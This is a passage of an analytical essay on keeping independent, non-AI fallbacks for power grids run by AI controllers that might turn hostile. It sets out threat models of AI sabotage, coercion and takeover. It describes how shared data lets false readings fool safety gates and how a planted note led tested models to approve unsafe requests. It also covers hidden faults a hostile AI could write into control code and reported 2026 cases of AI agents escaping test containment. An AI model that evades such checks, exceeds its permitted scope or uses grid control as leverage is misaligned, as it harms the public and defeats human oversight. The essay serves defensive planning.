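If each system has a 1% chance of failing (p) and 10% of those failures come from a cause that disables both (β), the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Engineers estimate β from records of floods, fires and faulty parts. They have no such record for hostile controllers, which could deliberately attack whatever the two systems share.

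### What a fallback shares with the controller

A fallback is likely to rely on the same grid data as the AI controller. An older dispatch solver uses the same measurements and network model as the AI it replaces, so false entries in either would distort its results too.

A backup control room may also share a computer network with the main one. Office telephones often run over that network too, so losing it could cut dispatchers off from the power stations they need to call. Links between sites are another weak point. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025), a brief from a US government laboratory that works on protecting industrial controls, discusses gaps in NERC's security standards beyond facility perimeters.

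Many companies check every password against one central directory, and whoever controls that directory can lock staff out of the fallback along with everything else. Password checks can hinder staff even without an adversary, as NATS found in 2023. An independent fallback needs its own accounts, which the AI has never held and no one can cancel through the main directory.

Backup copies are harder to separate, because a copy is useful only if it is recent and trustworthy only if it is old. Suppose a utility installed its AI controller two years ago and makes 200 changes a month to settings, line ratings and programs. If it keeps only the last 12 monthly copies, it has none from before the AI arrived. If it kept an older one, that copy is clean but 4,800 changes out of date. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to check each change against paper records or the equipment itself would take

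4,800 × 0.25 = 1,200 hours

to bring it up to date, or three weeks for a team of ten. Checking each month's changes as they happen would take about 50 hours a month and avoid the delay.

Systems that look separate on a network diagram may be connected through a company that sells both the AI and the older software, or a contractor who has access to both. Buying from a second supplier helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Utilities may not have a second supplier, since Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) describes them as lacking viable alternatives for many critical components.

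### A checker that reads the same data

Xia's paper measures how much damage one shared source of data can do on a local distribution grid with many solar plants. On sunny days the plants' output pushes up the voltage, so the operator caps how much power they may export. An AI agent asks to raise some of the caps. A conventional program, called a gate, predicts the resulting voltage and approves the request if the prediction is below 105% of normal.

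The agent and the gate use the same estimate of the grid's current state, which comes partly from readings that the solar plants report, so false readings can cause the same error in both. Suppose the highest voltage is really 104% and the request would add 1.5 points, raising it to an unsafe 105.5%. If false readings have lowered the estimate to 103%, the agent and the gate both predict 104.5%, and the gate approves the request.

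To test this, Xia simulated a standard test network with 26 solar plants. The gates could not see the network's true state and relied on a separate model built from the operator's records. The study sent each gate 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. In some cases, an adversary had falsified the solar plants' readings but could change nothing else. In others, there was no adversary but the operator's records contained a mistake, such as a solar plant listed on the wrong phase.

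| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false solar data | Safe requests rejected with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with standard tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, asking the solar plants for a second reading | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
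| Smart meters, used to recalculate the voltage, plus a small trial | 3.1% | 22% |

The ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack cases if it had received accurate data. Widening its margin didn't help much, because a margin wide enough to stop most of the attacks also stopped every safe request. Asking the solar plants again was almost useless, because the adversary controlled the second answer too.

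The best gate took readings from four customers' smart meters, which the adversary could not alter, and approved a request only if

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

at all four. In the example, a meter showing 104% gives 105.5%, and the gate refuses. The gate also tried a quarter or half of the requested change first and compared the result with the prediction. Its 22% of wrong refusals would go to a human operator. That is a heavy load, although every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit, and the check almost never refuses requests further away.

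How the gate used the meters mattered nearly as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the estimate alongside the solar data, the false readings mostly outweighed them, and the correction removed only about a sixth of the error. With both gates tuned to refuse about the same number of safe requests, this version approved 32% of the unsafe ones, while the direct check approved 8%. A utility that simply adds independent sensors to its existing software might therefore gain less than it expects.

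The direct check was also less independent than it first appeared, because it used the solar plants' own reports to predict the rise. An adversary who knew this got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then changed the gate to start its prediction from the caps the operator had set. Attacks designed against the improved gate succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 78% for the version that used meter readings in the estimate.

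Smart meters could only partly make up for mistakes in the records. When a solar plant was listed on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the best gate approved 12%. The meters were not independent of that mistake, because the map showing which phase each meter is on comes from the same records.

Xia also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models in the agent's place. In at least 89% of runs, they read the smart meters without being told to, and under false solar data none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. But a planted note saying that verification wasn't required led two of the models to approve three unsafe requests between them. Because these models were trying to do the job properly, a simple script that never called the checker is a better stand-in for a hostile controller. Under false data, the script caused a violation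 in all 52 unsafe requests when checking was optional and in none when approval was mandatory, though in the mandatory case it also released no solar power.

A mandatory gate works only if its inputs are true. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control layer around an AI assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid. The layer allows only approved tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's consent for actions with side effects and takes every number it displays from conventional software. These rules held in all 1,416 test runs. When the layer was removed, the same assistant acted without consent in all 45 runs that required it. But the layer checks only permission and the source of each number, so a number calculated from a false measurement would pass both checks.

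The same weakness affects a fallback. The Simplex switch described earlier works only if its safety check receives the true state of the system, and a dispatcher reading a falsified screen has the same problem. Xia's results are a reason to keep at least one set of measurements that the AI has never been able to write to, and to have a rule that those measurements take precedence over the rest. They could come from a substation gauge that someone can read out over the telephone.

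The study is a simulation of one network at single moments in time. Its adversary could not tamper with the smart meters, but an AI that ran the metering system could. Smart meters also take minutes to respond, so a check of this kind can protect dispatch and solar caps but is too slow for relays or governors.

### Control software that AI writes

If a utility uses an AI agent to maintain its old dispatch program or rewrite the code in its local controllers, people can still inspect the agent's work. But if they have not, the fallback depends on the system it is meant to replace.

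Most of the evidence concerns programmable logic controllers, the rugged industrial computers that operate valves, motors and conveyors. The controller works in repeated cycles called scans, each time reading its sensors, running its program and setting its outputs. *Spec2Control* (2025) evaluates AI-written control logic for several plants, so engineers are already taking the idea seriously, but none of the studies here shows how much of the code now in service came from AI.

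In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written programs in simulated plants that allowed physical failures, such as a gripper missing its workpiece. They wrote 100 tasks based on industrial project files and tested each program under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases, but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Among cases whose program had passed a basic check of its format and connections, 37% still failed or broke a safety rule.

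In a typical fault, the program commanded the gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. If the gripper was slow, the lift went up empty. A person reading the program would see the right commands in the right order.

Kim and colleagues also tried four methods in which AI writes the program and software then verifies it, but none gave consistent gains. In one case, the AI wrote both the controller and the properties that the verifier checked. Both required the first machine to hold a part until the next machine was confirmed to have received it, so the part could never move. The program passed verification because the properties contained the same mistake. This is the shared-evidence problem again, but with the specification instead of the measurements.

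*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with trusted versions after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly on 301 tasks. Checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of 157 faulty programs, and checking only the final scan missed 98. Many of the errors lasted a scan or two and then disappeared.

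These mistakes were unintentional, and the scores may improve. In the main comparison in *PLCWorld*, the models wrote each program in one attempt, without running it or seeing its errors. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 75% to 83% by generating several versions, repairing them and testing them. Neither study covers grid dispatch, and a careful engineer would test AI-written code much longer before installing it.

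A hostile author is a different problem. Suppose it writes a fault that appears only in the 20 hours a year, from the earlier example, when the grid is dangerously short of capacity. If staff run the fallback for one randomly chosen hour each month, the chance that any of the year's tests catches the fault is about

12 × 20 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2.7%

Staff could do much better by testing the program on simulated heatwaves, provided the AI didn't write the simulation. They could also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program can't break a stated rule. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses it to detect malicious logic hidden in controller programs. People would have to write the rules themselves, as the stuck machine in *PLCWorld* shows.

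The simplest way to protect a fallback is to keep the last version that people wrote and tested, and to let AI suggest changes but not install them. This would slow maintenance, and it is more realistic for a relay program with a few hundred lines of code than for a dispatch system with millions.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, human attackers tried to destroy equipment and data across Poland's energy sector. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's security service, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group.

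At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that carry measurements and commands between each site and the local grid operator. The operator could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity because the turbines and solar panels did not need its commands to run. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

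In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. These relays are the fastest layer of a grid and can run without a control room, but that does not automatically make them safe from an adversary. If staff can reconfigure a relay over a network, an intruder on that network can reach it too.

Security software blocked the data-wiping program at the large heating plant, where signs of an intruder went back several months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped the controllers at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and set a password that kept staff from restarting them. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network.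 The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Most of what went wrong involved things the sites shared. Devices at many farms still had the manufacturer's default passwords, and CERT Polska says the industry commonly reuses accounts across sites. The smaller plant belonged to none of the farms, but a private mobile data network run by the grid operator connected it to one of them. Substations commonly use such links as a backup for their main connection. A backup meant to keep the farms reachable had thus exposed a separate plant. In its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), CERT Polska warns that the same configuration is common in Poland and, as far as CERT Polska knows, widely used abroad.

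The attack gives the optimistic side good evidence that generation can continue without remote control and that clean backups can restore a plant within hours. But the attackers had been in the smaller plant's network for only about eleven days, whereas an AI controller might have worked there for years and written some of the backups itself. The staff also first blamed a contractor's engineers who were doing maintenance at the time, so they began restoring the plant before they knew they had an adversary. Against an opponent that could strike again, reloading the programs without first blocking its access might have restored the plant for only a few minutes.

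In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope several times. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to isolate them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These cases are relevant because the developers had believed the agents were contained, although none of them shows an AI seizing a power grid.

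### Controls that a network can't reach

Engineers have long given the most dangerous equipment a control that no computer can override. Many steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft. If the turbine spins about 10% too fast, the bolt moves outward and trips a valve that shuts off the steam. Software can't change the bolt's setting because someone has to stop the turbine and adjust it by hand.

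Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method for deciding where such protection is worth having, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers list the outcomes the company could not accept, such as losing several large transformers at once.
2. They map the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in each outcome.
3. They work out what an adversary would have to control to cause it.
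4. They change the design so that the adversary can't cause it even with that control, or so that staff can recover quickly.

Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the damage from an event by its probability, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI takeover. The laboratory's method doesn't need that estimate because it starts from the assumption that a determined adversary will get in. This assumption fits a hostile controller particularly well, since the utility has already given the controller access to its systems.

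Such controls can be very fast. In the earlier example, a fallback had only 5.1 minutes to take over from a hostile controller, compared with 16.1 minutes after a simple failure. A crew driving to a substation would probably arrive too late in either case. A mechanical trip acts within a second or so, and its main limitation is that it can do very little.

| Task | Substitute the AI can't reach | What it leaves uncovered |
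|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | A relay that staff can adjust only on site | Its settings become outdated unless crews visit |
| Limiting a turbine's speed | A mechanical trip | It saves the turbine but stops its output |
| Opening and closing breakers | Manual controls at the substation | Crews need time, vehicles and open roads |
| Setting generators' output | A solver on an offline computer, and telephones | Staff have to enter current data by hand |
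| Coordinating thousands of home batteries | A fixed rule inside each battery | The batteries can't respond to an emergency elsewhere |

The first three substitutes mostly protect equipment. They keep a hostile controller from turning an hours-long blackout into one that lasts until factories can build new transformers, but somebody still has to balance the grid. The offline solver helps with that and is cheap to own. A utility could keep it on an ordinary computer in a locked room, with a clean network model and printed instructions. Most of the cost would be staff time spent updating the model and practising with the solver.

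### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The United States has tried to encourage this kind of engineering by law. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, several senators noted that Ukraine's greater reliance on manual technology had probably limited the damage. They introduced a bill in 2016 and tried again in 2017 and 2019. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) describes the last of these bills, which proposed a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with energy companies that volunteered. According to MeriTalk, the bill named analog and non-digital controls, purpose-built control systems and physical controls as options for the pilot to consider.

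Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of a defence law. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the department had to look for new kinds of weakness in energy systems, evaluate ways to isolate the most critical controls and write a national engineering strategy.

The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists what came out of the work:

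- a national strategy for building security into the engineering of energy systems from the start
- a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards
- a reference design for grid control networks, with versions for substations, generation, small distributed sources and control centres
- a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems

These documents are useful, and a standards body is using the reference design in its own work. But the list includes no non-digital control that a utility installed or tested. Some volunteers may have tried such equipment without this becoming public, since the bill exempted information that companies shared with the government from disclosure laws. Six years after the law passed, the department's page still described the final report as "coming soon". On the public record, the pilot has improved the advice available to utilities, but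 it is unclear whether it has given any of them a better fallback.

The bill authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and reports. If a separate set of relays and manual controls costs $150,000 per substation, the $10 million would equip about 67 substations, in a country with tens of thousands. The cost looks more manageable for a single utility. One with 300 substations and a million customers would spend $45 million to equip them all, or $45 per customer. If it used the laboratory's method and found that 20 substations mattered most, equipping only those would cost $3 million, or $3 per customer.

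Separation also has a running cost, because staff can no longer change settings remotely. If each of the 300 substations needs two changes of settings a year, and each change takes two people half a day, the utility needs 600 days of work a year, or about three more employees. Those employees would also be familiar with substations, and the utility would need such people if it ever had to switch its breakers by hand.

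Coverage is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The pilot was voluntary and aimed at owners whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe, and the bill gave no agency power to write new rules. Those owners are a sensible place to start, but a wind farm of the kind hit in Poland would rarely qualify. Neither would a company that controls 50,000 home batteries, even though an adversary who reached them all at once could move as much power as a large generating plant.

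## How long the substitutes must last and what bargaining power remains

If the AI stopped work or sabotaged the grid in a conflict, an offline solver and human dispatchers would only need to keep enough power flowing for people to tolerate the shortage.

### Counting lost output in days

Let T₀ be the number of days until the fallback starts, s the share of normal output it sustains, and T₁ the number of days until full service returns. If nothing runs before the fallback starts, the loss in days of normal output is

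T₀ + (1 − s) × (T₁ − T₀)

Suppose full service returns after 60 days. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Fallback | Lost output |
|---|---|
| None | 60 days |
| 50% of output, starting after six hours | 30.1 days |
| 90% of output, starting after a week | 12.3 days |
| 90% of output, starting after six hours | 6.2 days |

In a long outage, sustained output matters more than a quick start. Raising output from 50% to 90% saves 24 days, while starting after six hours instead of a week saves only six days.

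These numbers affect which demands people can refuse. Suppose the AI demands 1% of output permanently, which is 3.65 days' worth a year. If people with a fallback refuse and lose 6.2 days of output, they come out ahead after 1.7 years. Without a fallback, it would take 16.4 years, and many governments would probably give in. The comparison assumes that refusing ends the AI's control for good, and that an AI that got its 1% would never ask for more.

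### Harm that the measure misses

A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 shows how misleading a count of lost days can be. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), ERCOT cut off customers for nearly three consecutive days, with 20,000 MW disconnected at the worst point. The grid's record winter peak was 69,871 MW, as FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) notes. If the cuts had stayed at their worst for three full days, with demand at that record, the loss would have been

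3 × 20,000 ÷ 69,871 ≈ 0.86 days

Energy Central's *FERC Addresses Electric Blackstart Problems* reports that 69% of customers lost power and over 200 Texans died in the freeze. Some of them would have died from the cold or on the roads even without the outages. Even so, losing less than a day's output during a freeze may be worse than losing 6.2 days' output spread over two mild months.

The harm from an outage can also grow faster than its length. Suppose a hospital keeps four days of diesel for its generators. Three separate three-day blackouts do it little harm if it can refill its tank in between, but a single nine-day blackout with no refill leaves it without power for five days. Water tanks and cold stores have similar limits, and each further day does more harm as more of these reserves run out.

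Who gets the remaining electricity matters as much as how much there is. A fallback running at 50% might be bearable if dispatchers could keep hospitals and water pumps supplied and rotate the cuts among everyone else, but it might be a disaster if they could only switch whole regions on or off.

The hospital's diesel also has to come by truck. If the freight companies have lost their AI schedulers in the same week, the grid and the freight network will pull each other down. Suppose the grid alone could sustain 90% of its output and freight alone 80%, and each loses another half a point for every point the other is short. Then

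grid = 0.9 − 0.5 × (1 − freight)

freight = 0.8 − 0.5 × (1 − grid)

The solution is about 73% for the grid and 67% for freight. Over the same 60 days, the grid's loss rises from 6.2 days to 16.2, although neither fallback is any worse. The coupling in this example is invented, but electricity and gas were coupled in Texas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *After The Lights Go Out, Then What?* reports that power plants meant to restart the grid often failed in 2021 because of frozen equipment and interrupted gas supply.

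### How long full service could take

Three months is a more useful planning period than an invented 60 days because it comes from official advice. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, asks infrastructure operators to be able to isolate their vital control systems from all other networks for that long while maintaining critical services. It warns that isolation will break business processes and that staff will probably have to do by hand the work that relied on connections between networks. It also asks operators to be able to rebuild those systems completely from offline, tested backups, with spare equipment already in place.

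Over 90 days, a fallback running at 90% of normal output loses 9.2 days' worth of output, and one running at 50% loses 45.1 days' worth. The agency is less concerned with total output than with critical services, meaning those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. It accepts that other services may suffer.

The agency's guidance is about human attackers, mainly those working for states. In *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, the agency and its international partners list advanced AI among the technologies making such attackers more capable. Three months could be too short if the threat were a hostile controller. Utilities would have to supply a replacement that people trust, and PJM needed nearly two years to introduce a new solver even though it was not under attack. Utilities would also have to find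 out what the old controller had changed. In Poland, the outage at the smaller heating plant was short, but CERT Polska needed more than three months to investigate an intrusion that had lasted about eleven days.

If equipment is damaged, the outage could last years. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the American president, put the wait for a new transformer at two to four years, compared with months in 2020. One factory in the United States quoted five years. Power Magazine reported that the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid in the second quarter of 2025. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that waits for the largest units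 can still reach four years.

Other countries also face long waits for grid equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* reports waits of up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021, and two to three years for cables. Direct-current cables can take more than five years.

Suppose a controller destroys a few transformers and the grid runs at 95% until new ones arrive 128 weeks later. The loss is

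0.25 + 0.05 × (896 − 0.25) ≈ 45 days

That is more than people would lose by running at half output for two months. If the utility could refurbish old transformers in six months, which some developers now do as a stopgap, the loss would fall to about 9 days. A relay or mechanical trip that keeps the AI from destroying transformers can shorten T₁ by more than two years.

The average waits are for ordinary orders, and National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* notes that they vary with the manufacturer, size and voltage. After an attack, a government could move the damaged utility to the front of the queue, but that would help much less if many utilities had lost transformers at once. Only one American company makes the special steel for conventional transformer cores, so manufacturers already rely on imports.

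Waiting times for control equipment are less well documented. Small industrial controllers are cheaper and more standardized than large transformers, so a utility can more easily keep spares. Staff can't always reset a damaged device, and Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports CISA's advice to plan for devices that no longer work at all, to limit long outages. Breakers and switchgear, which crews would need for manual operation, are also among the equipment delaying American grid projects.

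### The cost of keeping a fallback

Britain's grid operator, NESO, expected to spend £26.9 million over five years on the old systems its control room uses to match supply and demand, while it built their replacement, the Open Balancing Platform, for £103.5 million (*RIIO-2 Business Plan 3 Digital, Data, and Technology Annex*, 2025; 2018–19 prices). The old systems therefore add 26% to the cost of the new one, or about £5.4 million a year, which is 18 pence for each of Britain's roughly 30 million electricity customers.

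The comparison is imperfect because both generations are mostly conventional software, the old systems still did daily work, and the £26.9 million includes the cost of retiring one of them. A system kept only as a standby might cost less to maintain. But these are technology budgets, so the spare operators would cost extra.

NESO does not plan to keep paying for the Contingency Logger, the backup for the old balancing system, and has put it on its list of systems to retire. Even in its last months, this backup needed a new server and database upgrade. NESO is dropping it because the new platform will run in two data centres far apart. However, two copies of the same platform would share its weaknesses.

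The plan also describes how NESO successfully retired a separate scheduling system whose value no longer justified the investment it needed. Staff moved the functions they wanted to keep to the older balancing system or returned to their earlier methods. Evidently, a grid operator can go back to older tools when it has time to prepare. NESO's contractor then removed the scheduling system's hardware from the operational sites and disposed of or destroyed whatever it couldn't reuse, which made the decision hard to reverse.

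In Britain the energy regulator, Ofgem, reviews this spending, and customers pay for it through their bills. Charging them makes sense because they would suffer most of the loss. Suppose a utility supplies 20,000 MW on average, its customers lose $1,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without, and a fallback costs $20 million a year. Cutting a 60-day loss to 6.2 days saves customers

53.8 × 24 × 20,000 × $1,000 ≈ $25.8 billion

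The fallback then pays for itself if people need it more often than about once every 1,300 years. The $1,000 and $20 million are assumptions, but the fallback would not seem too expensive even if both were wrong by a factor of three.

A freight broker has to pay for a backup out of its own profits, and rivals without one can undercut it. It could still preserve some skill at low cost by having staff do a small share of the work by hand. C.H. Robinson's AI agents save over 350 hours a day on missed pickups. Doing 5% of that work by hand would take about 17.5 hours a day, or just over two eight-hour shifts. Those staff couldn't cover an outage on their own, but they could train the 42 or so other people needed to do all the work by hand.

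Companies have little legal reason to spend even that much, because the American version of CI Fortify isn't binding. In *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the guidance to become a baseline that companies will find hard to ignore after an incident. A company's board might therefore pay for a fallback partly to protect itself from lawsuits. The American guidance also assumes worse conditions than many companies' own plans do. Telephone, internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and the attacker may already be inside the control network.

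### Fallbacks that nobody has run

A backup that exists only in an inventory may not start. If q is the chance that it works, the expected loss is

q × (loss with the fallback) + (1 − q) × T₁

The fallback that should limit the loss to 6.2 days has an expected loss of 33.1 days if its chance of working is 50%. A proven fallback that sustains only half of output would lose 30.1 days. On these figures, the unproven fallback is preferable only if its chance of working is above about 56%.

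The best evidence on q comes from blackstart units, the power stations that can start without electricity from the grid. Grid operators almost never need them except after a total blackout. *FERC-NERC Blackstart Report* (Clark, Chasanov and colleagues, 2024) found that 82% of the region's blackstart units and the plants due to start next were unavailable during the 2021 Texas storm. ERCOT avoided a total blackout, so it did not learn how long a restart would have taken. During the later Winter Storm Elliott, 155 blackstart units had 248 outages, reductions in output or failures to start.

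These figures don't give q directly, because an operator may need only some of its units and extreme cold is an unusually hard test. But a hostile controller could choose to act during extreme cold. The Iberian blackout happened in mild spring weather, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some blackstart units failed then too.

Clark and colleagues recommend that when a blackstart unit has a second fuel, the start-up test should run on that fuel from beginning to end. If the unit starts on pipeline gas and then switches to oil, the test doesn't show that it could start after the gas had stopped. Similarly, if the AI prepares the data for a test of old dispatch software, the test doesn't show that the software could work without the AI. The European investigators of the Iberian blackout want mandatory blackstart tests every three years, or after significant changes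 to voltage control or protection, according to Digital Substation. Three years is too long for dispatch software. NESO releases a new version of its balancing platform every two weeks, so staff who last practised three years ago would return to a platform that had changed dozens of times.

Practice takes fairly little staff time. The control room in the earlier example has 53 operators and fills 210 shifts a week, or 10,920 a year. Two days of manual work for every operator would take 106 shifts, about 1% of the year's total. But managers can always put it off. NESO cut its spending on a new training simulator over the five years from £7.3 million to £0.5 million, mostly by delaying the work until the systems it has to imitate are ready.

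Running the real grid on a fallback also reduces output. NESO's control room called on batteries for 659 megawatt-hours a day in the three months before its new platform went live, and for 2,527 a day by the summer of 2024. If going back to the old software reversed the whole increase, batteries would deliver 26% of their summer 2024 output. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as new batteries, and batteries are still a small part of British supply. A utility could limit the loss by practising on a mild Sunday, but it would then learn little about how the fallback would perform on a hot weekday evening.

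Practice also reduces the AI's bargaining power, because a threat to stop work is weaker if the AI has watched people run the grid without it for a full day. A secret fallback would limit the damage just as well, but it couldn't discourage an AI from making the threat if the AI didn't know about it. But a visible exercise also shows the AI how long the changeover takes and which crews go where. A utility could reveal that the exercise succeeded and keep the telephone lists, passwords and network model offline.

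### AI's own need for the grid

So far we have assumed that the AI is free to carry out its threats, but it also needs electricity. An essay from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a chain of specialised companies around the world, whose engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship.

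According to the essay, a capable AI that tried to take over work such as making chips and maintaining its own grid would have to practise first or stake its survival on skills it had never tried. People would notice it doing this work much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could try to persuade or coerce the workers it needs, but there are many of them, in many countries.

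The essay concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, though it would also have less reason to seize power. A reader makes a stronger criticism in a comment below the essay. The reader accepts that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but objects that the essay never tries to solve the AI's problems from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. For a fallback, the important question is how many days the AI would need people.

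The answer differs for chips and for electricity. If chips wear out evenly over six years, a 60-day conflict costs the AI

60 ÷ (6 × 365) ≈ 2.7%

of its chips. Over the 128 weeks it takes to replace a transformer, it would lose about 41%. Its need for new chips is a good reason not to wipe out the people who make them, but would hardly restrain it in a dispute that lasts two months. Its need for electricity restrains it within minutes, unless it has another supply.

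Even the need for electricity only protects the parts of the grid that the AI uses. Suppose its data centres, and the services that keep them running, take 10% of a region's power. The AI could black out districts in the other 90% and still supply itself. If it cut off 2% of demand for 30 days, the region would lose

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 days

of output. People who would lose 6.2 days by switching to their fallback might reasonably put up with that once. After ten such cuts they would have lost almost as much as the switch would have cost them, and they would still have the AI. The better the fallback, the sooner it makes sense to use it.

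Selective cuts carry some risk for the AI. Disconnecting many customers at once can raise voltage, as happened in Spain, and shut down the part of the grid the AI depends on. The technicians who keep its data centres running may also live in the districts it blacks out, and could stop coming to work.

On-site power would weaken the restraint further, because an AI with its own gas turbines could threaten a wider blackout without switching itself off. pv magazine reports that developers of large data centres are increasingly looking to generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The turbines would still need gas, and parts of the gas supply need electricity. Clark and colleagues recommend that the states study how a blackout would affect gas deliveries, so it is uncertain how long the turbines could run during one.

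If dispatchers take over the grid, with crews at the breakers, they also decide which lines stay live, including the ones to the data centres. They could then cut the AI's power, as people could before it ran the grid. If the AI had its own gas turbines, someone would also have to close the valve that supplies them.
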